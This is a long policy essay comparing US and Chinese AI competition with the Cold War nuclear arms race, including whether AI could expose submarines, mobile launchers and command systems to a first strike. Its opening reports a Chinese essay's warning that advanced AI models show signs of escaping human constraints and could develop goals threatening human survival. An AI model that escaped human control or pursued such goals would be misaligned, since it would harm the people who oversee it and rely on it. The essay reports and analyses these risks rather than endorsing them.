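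Qing Yuan goes further in an essay published on 16 November 2026, warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The *Qiushi* website repeated the warning eleven days later in an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the editors evidently did not think it went too far.

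Even so, it is one sentence in a long essay. jacquesthibs points out that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst," which need not involve AI improving itself. Some may also read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan recommends firm safety limits along with room for industry to experiment, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay suggests starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also accuses unnamed "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and using national security as a pretext.

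Others in China have been more willing to consider a slower pace. In an interview with *People's Daily* (2026), the party's main newspaper, the AI ethicist Zeng Yi warned against letting AI development become an arms race and said it would be better to go a little more slowly and make safety solid. Zeng had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes that warning and another from the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had also been preparing for some of these risks. But the fear may not be widely shared. Klaassen and McDonald write that when researchers asked students at elite Chinese universities to rank existential risks, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war,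 pandemics and climate change.

Sheehan (2024) found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress. Both *Qiushi* pieces fit that description, since each combines a serious warning with criticism of American policy.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, partly because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also find that China is not obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public," as if it wanted to get there before the United States. A secret programme, however, would leave few traces in official speeches. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, similarly argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Chinese strategy puts long-term development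 first.

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, explains the difference with a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares, meaning practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and developing countries. The comparison fits the emphasis of the 2017 plan and AI Plus, but it assumes that no country can build superintelligence alone, and people who fear an AI race think one might well do so.

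Chinese companies' stated goals are a reason to doubt that everyone in China is pursuing only modest, practical uses of AI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises an NBC News report on how Alibaba publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence as goals. jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea." His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. If he is right, they could try hard to match human abilities without believing that the winner would dominate everyone else.

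Graylin describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive market rather than a single state project, but says Beijing can still direct companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. Beijing has recently pushed some leading laboratories to optimise their models for Chinese chips before release. With that power, the government could start racing later without having to build an industry first.

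Evidence about computing power is also hard to interpret. Graylin describes China's build-out of AI infrastructure as a fraction of the size of America's, but he puts the gap between the two countries' models at two to three months, down from a year or more. Zhou Li (2026), in the Chinese commentary *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 in one independent ranking.

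Klaassen and McDonald call semiconductors China's principal constraint, and think its shortfall in computing power comes more from a lack of chips than from reluctance to race. China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly, and they think it could put up the world's largest data centres faster and more cheaply than the United States if it chose to. On their account, the present shortfall is weak evidence of what Beijing would intend once it had enough chips of its own.

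When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold at the time. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have taken the chips. Beijing seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, a theme of the 2017 plan. That could help China race later on its own hardware, but it slows China's AI development now.

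Military programmes are weaker evidence of a race to AGI. The uses Kania described can rely on specialised systems, and an army could buy thousands of autonomous drones without trying to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the government's present policy. They are less clearly right about the companies, and they warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

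### How Chinese and American stakes compare

Official plans in both countries list growth, technological leadership and national security as what is at stake. NSCAI's commissioners wanted the United States to keep its rank, while Chinese planners wanted to regain one they believed China had lost. Both goals concern a way of life rather than the state's survival.

The American and Chinese documents differ more over domestic politics. The NSCAI commissioners worried about democracy but did not mention a government falling. The Chinese planners thought AI could protect or damage social stability. Their party has more to lose from instability because voters cannot replace the party peacefully. The two sides have similar concerns about values. NSCAI warned that China could export its system of control, and Qing Yuan accused some countries of forcing a single standard of values on others.

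Of these Chinese texts, Qing Yuan's mentions survival most explicitly, and it means humanity's survival, not China's. Jake Sullivan's warning about catastrophe was similar in scope. None of the Chinese texts describes defeat in AI as national enslavement, as Vance did, or calls for a Manhattan Project. Some Chinese scholars reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology outright. In *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, Su and Jia (2025) argue that the two differ in their basic properties and how they affect security, and that a Cold War framework oversimplifies the world by leaving out every country but two.

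Public documents may exaggerate this contrast. Chinese officials have good reason to sound calm and cooperative abroad, particularly when asking other countries to oppose export controls, while American politicians gain attention by sounding alarmed. The PLA also does not publish its most sensitive assessments.

China's fear of dependence has a firmer basis than America's. Chinese laboratories already depend on chips that Washington can withhold, and NSCAI wanted to keep China at least two generations behind in making them. Vance was imagining that Americans might one day depend on Chinese AI. The chip shortage puts structural pressure on China because it limits Chinese companies whatever Xi believes about American intentions, and a larger nuclear arsenal would not relieve it.

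## Why did nuclear powers keep competing during the Cold War?

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a secure second-strike capability. Their arms race continued for about two more decades, although nuclear revolution theory implies that it should have wound down soon afterwards. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic (long-range) warheads, but Glaser estimates that retaliation required hitting a few hundred targets at most.

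### The American build-up of the 1970s

Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), studied American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter. For much of that decade, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to improve relations and negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. The United States nevertheless spent heavily on counterforce weapons, which could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and made plans to fight a long nuclear war. Apart from a treaty restricting missile defences, the talks achieved little more than very high ceilings on the number of weapons.

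*H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Green's book with his reply, discusses two official estimates of what the build-up might achieve. In 1972, an analysis for the National Security Council found that improvements to America's Minuteman missiles could leave only 35 Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles after a first strike. The Soviet Union then had about 1,500. In November 1976, a State Department assessment predicted that in the mid-1980s, when the United States expected to have the new M-X missile, an American first strike would destroy nearly 90 per cent of all Soviet strategic warheads. The assessment called this "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike."

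Neither figure means that the United States could have survived a nuclear war. The 1972 analysis did not cover missiles on submarines, and Green thinks it was meant to undermine the administration's policy. In the 1976 forecast, a tenth of 10,000 warheads is still 1,000, several times as many as the Soviet Union would have needed to destroy American society, provided its commanders could still launch them. Green believes the United States came close to escaping nuclear stalemate but never did. The puzzle is why three presidents paid for weapons that would probably not have saved American cities.

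### Misperception, bureaucracy and the missile gap

Jervis thought that American officials were still applying pre-1945 ideas to nuclear war, a mistake he called "conventionalization." Destroying as many of the enemy's weapons as possible makes sense in a war of tanks and aircraft, but much less sense when the few hundred nuclear weapons that remain can still ruin the country. In Gavin's roundtable on Jervis, Tannenwald recounts that American planners kept this approach to all-out war anyway. She suggests that leaders also pursued missile defence and superiority because they found vulnerability politically and psychologically unacceptable.

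The "missile gap" is the best-known case of mistaken fear. In 1957, the year the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Gaither Report, an official American study, questioned whether the United States could keep up in the long run. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the gap was in America's favour. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

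In a second roundtable from Gavin's journal, on Green's book, Green notes that the White House was, however, remarkably calm about the Gaither Report. The episode is also weak evidence against nuclear revolution theory, since the Soviet Union did not yet have a secure second strike. But it shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a build-up that continues after the belief has been corrected. A similar mistake about AI could last longer, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how capable an unreleased model is.

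Other defenders of the theory blamed the armed forces, defence companies and hawkish politicians, who gained money or influence from new weapons. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives an example from 1974, when the Nixon administration wanted the option of sparing Soviet cities in a limited war, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. The military's targeting staff defined "city" in a way that meant a strike designed to spare cities would have obliterated them anyway. Officials in Washington did not find out until the 1980s.

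Commanders could evidently frustrate their civilian superiors, but that does not show they caused the arms race. Green replies that in this case the civilians wanted the more competitive plan. The military preferred its old all-or-nothing plan, which was closer to what nuclear revolution theory would recommend. Under Carter, the Air Force was willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets to keep its new bomber, the B-1. Carter took office sympathetic to the theory, but his administration turned towards counterforce within about a year.

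Glaser, who defends the theory, concedes in the debate published by Talmadge and colleagues that military pressure is at best an incomplete explanation, and he calls the steady civilian support for counterforce a puzzle. But he also notes that the leaders in Green's documents seldom asked how many Soviet weapons would survive an American attack, or how Moscow might respond over the decade it would take to deploy new weapons. Green answers that busy officials rarely had such calculations in front of them, and that the best ones are still classified. The documents are good evidence that civilian leaders chose to compete, but weaker evidence that they had thought it through, so Jervis may still be right about many of them.

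### When both sides claim to defend the status quo

Green is one of several recent critics of nuclear revolution theory, along with Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Francis Gavin, and Mark Bell, whose books Avey reviews together with Green's. They think nuclear-armed states had good strategic reasons to compete. One is that new technology can make a safe arsenal vulnerable again, but several of the others would hold even if both arsenals stayed safe.

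In theory, the defender's greater resolve makes crises rare, but only if both sides agree on who is defending the status quo. Between 1958 and 1962 the superpowers repeatedly confronted each other over West Berlin, a Western enclave about 100 miles inside East Germany. The Americans were defending their existing position in the city, which the Soviets could see as a threat inside their own bloc. When both sides see themselves as the defender, each expects the other to give way.

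Gavin doubts there would have been a Berlin crisis without nuclear weapons, since the United States would hardly have guaranteed a city it could not defend with conventional forces. In July 1961, the strategist Thomas Schelling advised Kennedy that if he had to use nuclear weapons over Berlin, he should aim to frighten Moscow rather than win the battle, and should plan for "a war of nerve." This advice makes little sense if the defender's advantage decides the outcome in advance.

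AI has no border or treaty to show who is defending what. American officials tend to treat their country's lead as normal and export controls as a way to protect it. Qing Yuan, in *Qiushi*, treated the controls as an abuse of national security. This part of the critics' argument therefore applies well to the quarrel about chips, but that does not mean the quarrel could lead to nuclear war. Green's rule of thumb is that an issue must be serious enough for a conventional war before it will start a nuclear competition. A country is unlikely to go to war because its rival has a better language model, but it might go to war over Taiwan.

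### Taiwan and the stability-instability paradox

According to the stability-instability paradox, stability at the level of all-out nuclear war makes conflict below that level more likely. If neither side could gain from a nuclear war, each can hope that the other will not start one over something smaller. In 1958 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that someone had called mutual deterrence an umbrella under which small wars could be fought, though he was sceptical of the idea. Deng Xiaoping later warned that China should prepare for conventional war, because if both sides had nuclear weapons, perhaps nobody would dare to use them. Bell makes the related point that the safety nuclear weapons provide can free a state to pursue its other ambitions.

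In Gavin's roundtable on Jervis, Glaser explains that the paradox is easy to overstate. Once two states have nuclear weapons, conventional war becomes more likely as the chance of nuclear escalation falls, but the paradox does not imply that conventional war is more likely than it would be in a world without nuclear weapons.

Taiwan shows how the paradox could drive competition in AI. China claims the island, while the United States sells it arms and might fight to defend it. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, a threat by either government to destroy the other's cities would be hard to believe. The outcome might then depend on whose conventional forces could find and sink ships, shoot down missiles and replace lost drones fastest. AI could help with all of these tasks, so both armed forces have a reason to compete in military AI even if both nuclear arsenals are perfectly secure.

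To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 100, expects to lose 20 in a conventional war, and counts a nuclear war as a loss of 10,000. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, the war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to Beijing before it considers the nuclear danger. A 0.3 per cent chance of nuclear war would cancel that gain. If better AI raised the chance of winning to 80 per cent, the war would be worth 80 − 20 = 60, and cancelling the gain would take a 0.6 per cent chance of nuclear war. In this example, better AI doubles the nuclear risk Beijing would accept, but the risk needed to deter it is still tiny.

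Jervis objected to the paradox, arguing that the nuclear risk never falls to zero. Even if neither government wanted a nuclear war, one of them might launch a limited strike or fire some of its weapons by accident. In a war over Taiwan, an American attack on what looked like a conventional missile battery could destroy nuclear weapons, because China's DF-26 missile can apparently switch between conventional and nuclear warheads in the field. Beijing might then think that the United States had begun to disarm it.

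The paradox therefore explains why both countries want better drones, sensors and battle software. It explains a race to AGI much less well, unless AGI would soon improve the same weapons. AI also makes Taiwan more important to both countries, because the island produces most of the world's advanced chips. Each side has a reason to keep the other from controlling the chip factories, but also a reason not to fight there, because a war would put them at risk.

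### Reassuring allies

The United States also promised to defend its allies, but an ally could doubt that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. A larger and more capable nuclear force might limit the damage the United States would suffer in a war, which would make its promise easier to believe. Gavin argues that few allies would have trusted the United States if it had accepted nuclear parity with the Soviet Union. Reassured allies also had less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. According to this argument, the United States needed more weapons to protect its allies than it would have needed to protect only its own territory.

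In the late 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile aimed at Europe. Jasen Castillo, a political scientist writing in the second of Gavin's roundtables, recounts that American officials at first thought it posed no new threat, because NATO already had nuclear forces to counter it. The allies, especially West Germany, persuaded them that they had to respond. Castillo suspects that the arms race would still have happened without the American commitment to Europe, but would have been much less intense.

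Green found only some direct evidence that American policymakers in the 1970s connected allies' confidence with the balance of long-range weapons. The allies often cared more about nuclear forces in Europe itself. They would have suffered terribly even in a conventional war, so they may have wanted the threat of early nuclear use to prevent one.

In Asia, AI could make American promises more credible without changing the nuclear balance. If drones and missile defences helped the United States protect Japan at lower cost, Japan would have less reason to doubt that the United States would fight. This applies mainly to military systems, since better chatbots would not help defend Japan. It also applies much more to the United States than to China, whose only formal defence treaty is with North Korea. Avey argues more generally that the pressures the critics describe do not affect all nuclear-armed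 states equally.

Green concludes from this that avoiding a new nuclear arms race would probably require the United States to give up some of its commitments. He thinks it is no coincidence that Glaser, who defends nuclear revolution theory, is also the leading advocate of ending America's commitment to Taiwan. If Green and Glaser are right, part of the pressure to compete comes from what the United States has chosen to defend.

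### Making the rival spend more

Green also argues that a state can benefit from an arms race without escaping nuclear stalemate. If one side can improve its weapons cheaply while the other must spend heavily to keep its arsenal safe, it can force its rival to take money from other parts of its armed forces. It may also persuade its rival to behave more cautiously. Green calls this efficient competition. It works as long as the rival fears for its future ability to retaliate, even if it never loses that ability.

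In the 1970s the United States had better technology, while the Soviet Union was better at getting its economy to mass-produce weapons. American negotiators therefore had good reason to seek limits on the number of weapons and leave most improvements in quality unrestricted. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made agreements harder to verify. Henry Kissinger, who ran foreign policy under Nixon and Ford, thought counterforce weapons would divert Soviet defence spending.

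Defence spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy. Austin Long (2025), in *Variable MADness*, reports a CIA estimate from the mid-1980s that defence had taken 16 to 18 per cent of Soviet GDP since at least the late 1970s, probably at least double the American share. The Russian historian Irina Bystrova puts the Soviet share at 25 per cent, and calculates that defence absorbed 75 per cent of Soviet research and development investment. Long thinks the Soviet Union was unfit for the kind of competition that had developed.

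These figures do not show how much of the burden came from American counterforce weapons. A commenter on Long's essay argued that the Soviet Union could easily have kept its ability to retaliate, and that the real expense came from insisting on parity with the United States. Glaser doubts that making a rival uncertain about its future arsenal does much to deter it now. Fiona Cunningham, another of Green's reviewers, found little sign that American leaders had worked out how a larger arsenal would give them leverage when the Soviets could still destroy American cities. Green replies that spending, alliances and diplomacy can all change without anyone winning a crisis. Efficient competition probably did put pressure on Moscow, but it is hard to tell how much of that pressure came from Moscow's own choices.

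American policy on AI resembles this strategy in that export controls force China to spend heavily on chip-making, where it is weakest. But AI is less suited to wearing a rival down than missiles were, because data centres and power stations can pay back part of their cost through civilian use, while missiles earned nothing for the Soviet economy. Chinese companies, as well as the state, are paying for the build-out. Given China's strengths in electricity and construction, a long competition would not necessarily favour the United States.

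### Where nuclear weapons restrain states

The critics have not shown that nuclear weapons make no difference. Perkovich, in his review *The Revolution That Failed*, complains that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory. Sagan makes a milder form of this criticism, and Green replies that even a theory meant as advice implies something about behaviour, because if its advice is the only rational course, governments that ignore it must be making some kind of mistake. This reply has some merit, but the critics agree with the theory's defenders on the most important point. Lieber and Press write that no two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war against each other, and the other critics say much the same. The peace could have other causes, such as trade or the distribution of power, but it is still remarkable given how hard these states otherwise competed.

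The nearest exception is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, the only conflict that a widely used dataset of wars counts as one between two nuclear-armed states. d'Ambruoso points out in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!* that Pakistan attacked with limited numbers of men in unmarked uniforms, which suggests that it was deterred from trying anything bolder. India decided early not to expand the war. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, but they probably helped contain it.

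Avey thinks that fear of inadvertent escalation, meaning nuclear use that senior leaders never intended, explains much of this restraint. He argues that this fear leads leaders to avoid war but not an arms race because the danger changes in a crisis. In peacetime, few leaders know the details of their own war plans and nuclear use seems remote, but in a crisis, forces go on alert and things start to go wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American U-2 spy plane accidentally flew into Soviet territory. "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. The following year the superpowers set up a hotline, which d'Ambruoso counts among several examples of leaders learning from a nuclear scare.

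China is the best evidence that states can decline to race. For decades it kept a small arsenal, without disaster, while the superpowers built enormous ones. Cunningham suggests that a book about Chinese nuclear strategy would have to be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. Green admits that he cannot explain China's behaviour during the Cold War, and says he will have been wrong about China today if Beijing stops well short of an assured destruction capability. China's build-up since then supports his view, although it could also be a reluctant response to American counterforce weapons.

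The evidence fits the pattern Green describes, in which nuclear weapons restrain an activity less the further it is from a decision to use them. They strongly discourage invading a nuclear-armed state or starting a major war with one, and they make leaders more careful once a crisis becomes dangerous. They have much less effect on small wars, and they did not stop governments from building weapons, seeking allies or trying to exhaust a rival's economy. Most AI competition is over chips, talent, markets and technical standards, which are very far from a nuclear launch, though software that helps a navy find missile submarines is much closer.

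## Could AI make a nuclear arsenal vulnerable?

A government could accept everything in nuclear revolution theory and still fear for its survival if it thought its second-strike capability would not last. Its submarines might be safe today but easy to find in ten years, once a rival had better AI. Falling behind in AI would then threaten the arsenal it was relying on for protection.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that arsenals were losing their protection before modern AI arrived. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article on counterforce, leaps in weapon accuracy and a revolution in remote sensing make silos and mobile launchers more vulnerable. Lieber and Press accept that nuclear stalemate was real in the later decades of the Cold War, but add that very accurate nuclear weapons could now destroy their targets with almost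 no radioactive fallout, which would remove one reason not to attack. Carr and MacDonald of MIT objected that better technology does not by itself mean a new era, and asked for much stronger evidence.

AI could speed up the change that Lieber and Press describe, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can read. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) consider three ways an attacker might use AI: to find and destroy the weapons, to block the order to retaliate, or to shoot down the missiles that survive. They think AI would help with all three, but doubt it would make any attacker certain enough to try.

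### How good an attack would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of destroying all 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
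| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of launchers is realistic. Arms Control Today reports that China has around 140 intercontinental missiles in older silos and on trucks, not counting its new silos.

Raising the attacker's effectiveness from 95 to 99 per cent makes complete success about 60 times as likely, but the attacker would probably still face retaliation. The defender can also regain much of the lost safety by adding launchers. With 200 of them, an attacker who is 99 per cent effective has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all.

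An attacker would not know these percentages beforehand, as the political scientist James Fearon stresses in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," his essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so he doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. A president might be told that the chance was 99 per cent when it was actually 95.

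### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Finding a submarine requires picking a faint signal out of heavy noise, which machine learning is good at. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described how AI might combine sonar with magnetic detectors that register a steel hull and radar satellites that look for the slight surface wake of a submerged submarine. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that sensors in narrow passages could warn when a submarine went through.

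Many of the obstacles are physical. Small drones carry little power and communicate poorly underwater, so one that found a submarine might soon lose it or fail to report it. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks monitoring even these would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Defenders can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep the real submarines in protected waters near home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fearon passes on a colleague's more unusual idea of putting them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no hostile navy could reach them.

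In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks the attacker's prospects are much better. He expects AI to make engineering so cheap that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead could watch all the oceans with radar satellites. It could add satellites with lasers that detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. The lasers need clear weather, and Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily. Continuous tracking would still depend on underwater drones. He expects AI to make the drones more autonomous, but that would not by itself give them more power or extend their communication range.

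Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers have plenty of pictures to train software to recognise them. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink that area by orders of magnitude.

But a sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads would narrow the search, but doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the circle's area. This is why simple countermeasures can work against sophisticated AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest faster launchers, nets over roads, dummy vehicles and fewer radio signals. An attacker could respond by striking sooner. Pimpale points to submarine-launched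 missiles on low trajectories, which could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach only about 140 square kilometres, even before AI narrowed the search.

AI could also help a defender hide its arsenal. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine." Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally impossible, however good the AI. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. A problem can be impossible to solve in general even though many particular cases are manageable, so Geist's argument gives less assurance than convincing decoys would.

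### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. An attacker that disabled them for long enough might not have to find every launcher straight away, because crews without orders normally would not fire.

This breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off all 100 launchers until the attacker can destroy them, and otherwise has no effect. The chance that none retaliates rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006). The attacker's chance of stopping any particular launcher rises only from 95 to 95.5 per cent, so a planner who assessed the launchers one by one would miss nearly all of the danger.

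A shared cause can also make the whole attack fail. If the attacker relied on one detection system that either worked perfectly or was completely fooled, a 95 per cent chance of success would leave a 5 per cent chance that all 100 launchers survived. The attacker would then face a small risk of retaliation by the whole force instead of near-certain retaliation by a few launchers.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may be the weakest part of some arsenals. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that more accurate weapons and better sensors have made nuclear forces, and especially the systems that command them, less likely to survive an attack. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts and to attack warning satellites. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale cites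 Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed that AI could discover software vulnerabilities. He thinks such a model is unlikely to be able to hack a warning system outright but might confuse or delay one.

Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists searching for cyber vulnerabilities among the less risky uses of AI in the nuclear field. Fearon recommends keeping critical systems off outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. He also points out that disabling communications works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

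The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and they do not all run on the same software. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States are at least 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. A hacker would need lasting access to the enemy's networks, which risks discovery. The hacker also could not test malware on the real target without seeming to start a nuclear attack.

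Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, although Horowitz notes disagreement about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. These arrangements make the weapons depend less on a single chain of command, but they make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

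### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Even an imperfect missile defence would help an attacker. In the example of 100 launchers, suppose each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defence stops four out of five. The chance of stopping each launcher's attack, before or after it fires, then rises from 95 to 99 per cent, and the chance of escaping retaliation altogether rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent.

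Stopping four out of five would be very difficult. Most land-based missiles fly between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, at about 20 times the speed of sound, and they can release decoys that resemble warheads on radar. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single missile but would succeed far less often against a barrage. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, predict trajectories and design lighter interceptors. But it would need good data about enemy decoys, which a rival could spoil by altering its missile tests.

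Cost has been another obstacle to missile defence. Pimpale gives the example of a $10 million interceptor used against a $1 million missile. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. If interceptors cost $100,000 while a rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would become worthwhile, and a country could put tens of thousands of them in orbit.

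Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In his example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but a tenfold fall would only bring its cost down to the missile's. He reports that research, administration and sales make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require AI to cut production costs by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that component prices include a lot of engineering too. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Large savings are plausible, but he has not shown that they would be large enough to favour the defence.

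Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Fearon notes that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, and that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences.

### Where Fearon differs from Lieber and Press

Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against a country that has arranged its forces well. His main example is North Korea, which is far weaker than Russia but still quite safe from invasion. He concedes that North Korea can also threaten Seoul with ordinary missiles, so nuclear weapons may not be the only reason it is safe.

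Lieber and Press can accept that certainty is impossible and still say that arsenals are becoming more vulnerable. How much that matters depends partly on how much damage an attacker would accept. Jervis saw little sense in counterforce if the surviving weapons could still ruin the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, the use of counterforce and defences to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says damage limitation has long been American policy. This dispute is about how much a government is willing to lose, so better technology cannot resolve it.

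Fearon has the better argument about whether a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war. Few political goals would justify risking whole cities on an untested plan. He is less reassuring about arms races, because he expects that if AI weakened existing arsenals, states would respond with more weapons and new ways of deploying them, at considerable cost and risk. Carr and MacDonald criticised Lieber and Press for calling arms racing "nearly inevitable," but Fearon's prediction is fairly close to that.

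### Why a small doubt can justify urgency

Governments take years to build submarines and silos, so one that waits for proof of a rival's breakthrough may have waited too long. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI creates military advantages with how fast other states adapt. If the advantages come faster, an arsenal could be vulnerable for a while even though a good defence exists, and a very rapid leap in AI would make this more likely. The threatened state may also not see the danger coming, since software that gets more out of existing satellite pictures might not be visible in the way that thousands of new ocean sensors would be.

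The stakes are so high that even a small doubt can justify heavy spending. Suppose leaders see a 2 per cent chance that their arsenal will become vulnerable within ten years, and would give up 100 years of their AI budget to prevent this if it were certain. Removing the 2 per cent risk would then be worth two years' budget to them. They would spend that much even if the real chance were zero, as long as they believed it was 2 per cent. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do.

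A government worried about its second strike does not necessarily have to race for AI leadership. It could buy decoys, quieter submarines and better communications, and many of these measures do not require the world's best AI. Pimpale disagrees, because he thinks a country that fell far behind would pay more for each new silo than its rival paid to overcome it. But his argument requires a large lead, and Graylin's estimate that Chinese models are only two to three months behind American ones suggests that neither country has one now.

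Some protective measures would themselves be dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that a state afraid of AI surveillance might let launcher crews fire on their own authority, or shorten the steps needed to retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a government might feel pressure to use its weapons before an attacker found them. An exaggerated belief about AI could create these dangers as easily as an accurate one.

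### Do the American and Chinese documents give this reason?

Neither the NSCAI commissioners' main statements of the stakes nor China's 2017 plan presents AI leadership as a way to protect a threatened second-strike capability. This omission is only weak evidence that the governments don't fear such a threat, because a government that doubted its own deterrent would have good reason to hide those doubts from its enemies.

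China's silos are a better sign of such doubts, since Kristensen and colleagues think Beijing built them partly to protect its missiles from a first strike. Beijing has grounds for concern, because US strategy still includes striking an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they could do, and the United States keeps forces for that purpose, according to CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. But China has responded mainly by building more missiles and silos, and there is little sign that its government is racing to build AGI.

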